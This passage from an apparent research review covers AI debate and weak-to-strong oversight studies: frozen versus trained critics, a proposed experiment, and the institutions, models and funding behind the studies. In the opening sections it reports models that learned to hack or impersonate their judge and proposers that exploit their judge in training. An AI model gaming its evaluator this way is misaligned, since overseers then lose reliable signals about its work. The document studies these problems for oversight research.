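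Best-of-N also misses the kind of judge hacking that appeared in training. It selects separately for each question, so it can't show a model learning a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. It can't select behaviour that the original model almost never produces, either. Arcadia's debaters had no private reasoning, so the critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. In a check on the programming questions, letting the judge reason before its verdict did not change the main conclusions.

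### Whether the critic has to learn

Arcadia's result suggests that a frozen critic may be enough. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic, and the team called joint training essential. Wells and colleagues did not test a frozen critic.

The two findings may apply to different stages of training. A fixed critic could be useful at first, then become less so as the proposer learns what the critic overlooks. *RLAC* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Its critic suggested a test that the proposer's program might fail, and other software ran the test. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a fixed critic, but stayed above 39% with a critic trained alongside the proposer.

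Training the critic improved the programs only slightly. They passed 93.3% of the 164 problems in a standard coding test with the trained critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems. When the same team trained models to write biographies, the model facing a frozen critic scored slightly higher for factual accuracy, but only because it made fewer claims. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, against 21.6 for the model facing a trained critic.

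The critic in *RLAC* also gained nothing by bluffing, since it earned a reward only when the other software confirmed the error. A critic that has to persuade a judge can learn to find more errors, to exaggerate, or both. Freezing that critic would keep the exaggeration from getting worse, but the critic would also keep missing the same kinds of errors.

DeepMind gives little evidence on this point. It mentions the frozen critics in one sentence, without figures, and describes them as models accessed through an API, so they may have differed from the trained critic in ways other than being frozen.

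A direct test would start every run with the same model, judge, problems and word limit, and vary only the critic:

| Critic | What the run would show |
|---|---|
| None | How soon the proposer exploits the judge |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | Whether ordinary criticism is enough |
| Trained alongside the proposer | Whether learning improves the result |
| Trained in an earlier run, then frozen | Whether the benefit comes from skill or from continuing to adapt |

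The proposer and critic would need separate parameters. Otherwise, training the critic to find mistakes might also improve the proposer's solutions, even if the critiques had no effect on the judge. The proposer should also receive the same number of training examples in every run, since DeepMind's debates used half of each batch to train the critic.

The runs must continue well past the point where the proposer without a critic starts losing accuracy. If Arcadia's result carries over to training, the proposer with the frozen starting model will finish about as accurate as the one with the learning critic. If DeepMind is right, the proposer with the frozen model will do well at first and then fall behind. The team should also record how often the judge rejects correct solutions, because a learning critic could preserve the proposer's accuracy while making the judge less reliable, as Wells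 and colleagues found.

Accuracy at the end of training is a better basis for comparison than peak accuracy. Detecting a difference as small as the one between DeepMind's two peaks would take about 6,800 independent test answers per condition, by the formula used earlier for human judgments, and variation between repeated runs would add uncertainty. The gap should be much larger at the end of training if a proposer has learned to exploit its judge.

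Three runs with each of four critics, plus three with correct-answer rewards, make 15 runs. At $250 each, they would cost $3,750, though harder problems and longer reasoning would cost more. Applying best-of-N to the same models and problems beforehand would show whether it predicts the early part of training, and whether its predictions fail once the proposer has had time to adapt to the critic.

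## Who ran the studies, and with whose models and money

Resources only partly explain who ran the full list of studies. Many of the experiments described so far cost a few thousand dollars or less, which a university group could usually afford. The studies that retrained the most capable models came from the companies that own those models.

For each main study, the table shows where the researchers worked, which models they used, how they got access and who supported them. An empty cell in the last column does not mean that a study had no outside support.

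| Study | Institutions | Main models | Access | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Mainly New York University | None | Hired writers and judges | |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 family | Internal models, trained | In-house |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | New York University, Cohere, Anthropic | GPT-4 | 19 human participants, model calls | |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Anthropic | Models at the level of Claude 2 | Internal models, trained | In-house |
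| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | University College London, Speechmatics, MATS, Anthropic, Redwood Research, FAR AI | GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Mixtral | Model calls, hired judges | |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemini, Gemma, GPT-3.5 | Prompting only | In-house |
| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | New York University | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4-Turbo | Open weights, trained; fine-tuning through OpenAI | Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Open Philanthropy, US National Science Foundation, university computing centre, Constellation, OpenAI credits |
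| EleutherAI, 2024 | EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | Open weights, trained | |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 13 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o | Prompting only | |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic, partly through its Fellows Program | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Qwen3 4B, Claude | Open weights, trained; internal models | In-house |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Harvard University | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Open weights, trained | |
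| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | MATS | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Open weights, trained on a rented service | |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Palaestra Research, one independent author | Qwen3.5, gpt-oss, Gemini, Claude | Prompting only | Coefficient Giving, Thinking Machines credits |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Arcadia Impact, with outside mentors | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, open-weight judges | Model calls, open weights | UK AI Security Institute |
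| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Internal model, trained | In-house |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | University of Genoa, University of Buenos Aires and others | Claude Opus 4.5, eight judge models | Model calls, open weights, 507 human participants | Brazilian AI governance centre, Kairos, Anthropic credits |

MATS is a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Redwood Research and FAR AI are non-profit AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving is a charitable funder that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

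### When only the owner could do the work

Only OpenAI had the GPT-4 family of models that Burns and colleagues studied, and it has never released the smaller ones. A university could not have bought access to these models in 2023, whatever its budget.

Google DeepMind's debate training was just as hard for outsiders to copy. The team retrained all the parameters of its Gemini model, using a proprietary algorithm and set of mathematics problems. Only the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was publicly available. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also reports progress as a percentage of the training run rather than in steps, so it is difficult to estimate the compute needed to repeat it.

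In both cases, permission to use the models mattered more than money. The closest exception was at New York University (NYU), where Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as their judge, but they could do this only through OpenAI, which is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind trained debaters in 2026, and so did Lennie Wells and Joan Velja, who worked on a similar game during a MATS placement. Wells and Velja used open-weight models and Tinker, a training service that the company Thinking Machines rents out, at about $250 a run. Julian Michael was therefore only partly right when he said in the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that, because the next stage would need more people and compute, it "might be most doable by places with a lot of those resources".

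DeepMind's resources let it run a better experiment, with a more capable model, harder problems and repeats of most set-ups. Wells and Velja reported one run of each set-up and left out some of the controls they wanted. Their smaller budget still let them study the question, but it limited how much they could conclude.

### What a small budget changes

Some teams explain how cost affected their choices, which is more direct evidence than their affiliations. Wells and colleagues' first budget was too low by roughly a factor of ten because it left out the repeated debates on each question. They later moved away from Tinker to make training cheaper and faster.

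Arcadia Alignment turned off Claude Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning to save money, and used only open-weight judges. An open-weight judge gives the probability of each answer in a single call, whereas Arcadia would have had to ask a proprietary judge the same question many times. Debates with more turns would have multiplied the calls again, so Arcadia stopped at one rebuttal.

Large companies also limit how much training they do. Anthropic has its own family of models, but Wen and colleagues ran their search on two small Qwen models, partly to keep training runs short. DeepMind trained only one model on correct answers.

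Universities rather than companies led most of the experiments with human judges, even though these need the most paid labour. NYU hired 19 people to write and judge debates, and Michael says they included half of the university's debate team.

Carro and colleagues had funding from a Brazilian centre for the study of AI governance and from the Kairos Pathfinder Program. They also won Anthropic credits when Zurich AI Safety selected their project as one of the best at an event in Switzerland. Before recruiting, they calculated that they needed at least 200 participants, and they analysed responses from 507. Their debater was Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger model than the group could have trained itself.

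Neither of DeepMind's debate studies used human judges, though Google could easily have paid for 507 participants. DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes using one generation of models to judge the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed. A model judge therefore suited the study's question, regardless of what human judges would have cost.

The study by Khan and colleagues brought together university and company researchers. Akbir Khan, the first author, and three of the other nine authors were at University College London. Four authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation, two of them alongside Redwood Research or FAR AI. The remaining two listed MATS, one of them together with Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI that anyone could pay to use, so the experiment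 did not depend on access to Anthropic's internal models.

### People who moved and code that others reused

Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong paper. Both later joined Anthropic, where they worked on the automated search for weak-to-strong methods. They kept the research question and the measure of success, performance gap recovered, but not the GPT-4 family of models. They could continue because the work did not depend entirely on OpenAI's models.

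Debate research has a similar centre at NYU. Samuel Bowman co-wrote four of the studies: two by Parrish and colleagues, the experiment with student debaters, and the one by Khan and colleagues. Funding awarded to him also supported the study by Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael. Rein and Michael had worked on the student debates.

Anthropic's first attempt to train debaters belongs to the same group of projects. Ansh Radhakrishnan writes in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that the attempt was based on the original debate proposal and an agenda developed at NYU and Anthropic. Radhakrishnan, who also co-wrote the study by Khan and colleagues, thanks Bowman, Khan, Michael, Arnesen and Leike in the update.

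Elasky and colleagues at Palaestra Research ran their experiments by extending debate software that Samuel Arnesen originally wrote at NYU. They had to adapt it to programming problems and puzzles and pay for the model calls. They also thank Michael and Jiaxin Wen, the first author of Anthropic's weak-to-strong search, for helpful conversations.

Six of the 13 debate studies in the table have a direct link to the NYU group through shared authors, funding, code or research agendas. NYU had no frontier model of its own.

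The two 2026 projects on training against a judge that were run outside Google DeepMind and Harvard are also connected through Jacob Pfau, who mentored Wells and Velja and was one of Arcadia's outside collaborators. The two teams commented on each other's drafts, and Wells and Velja knew of Arcadia's result with unoptimised critics before it came out. Their reports are therefore weaker evidence of independent interest in debate than the teams' separate affiliations suggest.

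Who took up these questions may have depended more on the people involved than on money. Meta has enormous computing resources, and at least six of the studies in the table used its Llama models, but none of the authors worked there. Meta may have done similar work without publishing it, however, and a wider selection of papers might include its researchers.

The two explanations are also hard to separate because researchers tend to move to places with resources. Leike and Kirchner went from one company with frontier models to another. Bowman connected students with Anthropic and also brought grants. The same network can lead to funding, model credits and advice.

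Some teams entered the field without such links. None of the 17 authors in Carro's group wrote any of the other studies in the table, and neither did Guan and Hou at Harvard. Both teams were able to begin with just published papers and downloadable models.

### Grants and the 20% compute pledge

OpenAI announced $10 million in grants alongside its weak-to-strong paper in December 2023. Graduate students, academics and other researchers could apply for funding to work on aligning superhuman AI, and the company was especially interested in weak-to-strong generalization. The announcement named no recipients, so it does not show how much of the money went to these experiments. The table lists OpenAI as an outside supporter only once, for the API credits it gave NYU.

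In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, which wrote the weak-to-strong paper, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had not kept the pledge. The magazine's sources said the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never gave it close to 20%. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

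A researcher's employer is therefore only a rough guide to how much compute they can use. OpenAI staff could train GPT-4, which nobody at a university could do, but they still competed with the company's other projects for processors. As the pledge shows, an announced sum is also poor evidence of what researchers received.

Public money has since become more important. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched an international fund for alignment research with an initial £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that sum with the about $12 million Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight the previous year. Open Philanthropy was the largest charitable funder in this field and Transformer's main funder.

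The fund soon grew beyond its initial £15 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The smallest would pay for over 200 training runs at the price Wells and Velja paid, if none of it went to salaries.

Recipients can also get cloud computing, API credits and advice from UK AISI's researchers. The other funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia, so companies that keep their strongest models closed are helping to pay for outside research. The programme is no longer taking applications. UK AISI considered a similar one unlikely in 2026 but expected to offer other academic grants.

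The founders of Arcadia's alignment team describe applying for such a grant in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026). They applied to the UK fund with a plan to hire researchers who would work with UK AISI's own alignment team. After UK AISI approved the money, they began hiring and applied to Coefficient Giving for more compute.

Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal. The total of $10,000 would cover 40 of Wells and Velja's runs. The team now has eight people working on three main projects. At an assumed $50 an hour per person for a 40-hour week, the team would cost $16,000 a week, more than the roughly $14,000 for the debater calls in its best-of-N study. Salaries for a group like this soon exceed the price of the experiments, so compute credits alone would not be enough to start such a group.

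The funding also depends on a few people and organisations. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal in 2018, is now UK AISI's chief scientist. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, April 2025) described UK AISI's alignment team as doing its own research and funding work elsewhere, with debate among its subjects. When the account of the team's first months appeared, Erin Robertson, one of Arcadia's founders, was working part-time at Coefficient Giving and was about to join it full-time.

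These links can help good projects find money quickly, because the funders understand the work. But a few people's views of debate can also affect how much research gets done on it. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported both the NYU and Palaestra projects. If it and UK AISI lost interest in debate at the same time, several groups would need new funding.

API credits pay for more calls to Claude or Gemini but do not remove the restriction on training those models. Cloud computing and Thinking Machines' credits help with open-weight models. An outside group would need Google's permission as well as a grant to repeat DeepMind's experiment on the same Gemini model.

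### Studies that never happened

A table of published studies includes only teams that found enough money, people and access to finish, so it shows little about how many others were stopped by a lack of resources. A group in Buenos Aires completed a large experiment, which shows that such work was possible there, but not how many similar groups failed to get funding.

Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed. The agents in their study recorded every failed experiment automatically, so a later team could avoid repeating it. Human researchers rarely keep such complete records, and a company may have commercial reasons not to release them.

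OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also have run weak-to-strong or debate experiments that they never made public. If so, the table understates how much of this work happens inside companies. It could also make the methods look more effective than they are, since a company might be more willing to publish a success than a failure on one of its products.

Acknowledgements name funders but seldom give amounts, so $500 of credits can look the same as $50,000. Affiliations don't show who paid, either. Speechmatics appears on the paper by Khan and colleagues because one author worked there, which doesn't show whether the company contributed money.

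The reasons for missing conditions within a study are just as hard to determine. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges of debates but only one, Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge of consultancy. Cost could explain the difference, but so could limited time or a greater interest in debate.

Fortune's report on refused requests for processors is unusual because it covers research that people wanted to do but could not. Funders have similar evidence in the applications they reject. If UK AISI published anonymous summaries of the proposals it turned down, including the compute and staff requested in each, researchers could begin to estimate which experiments were never run for lack of funding.
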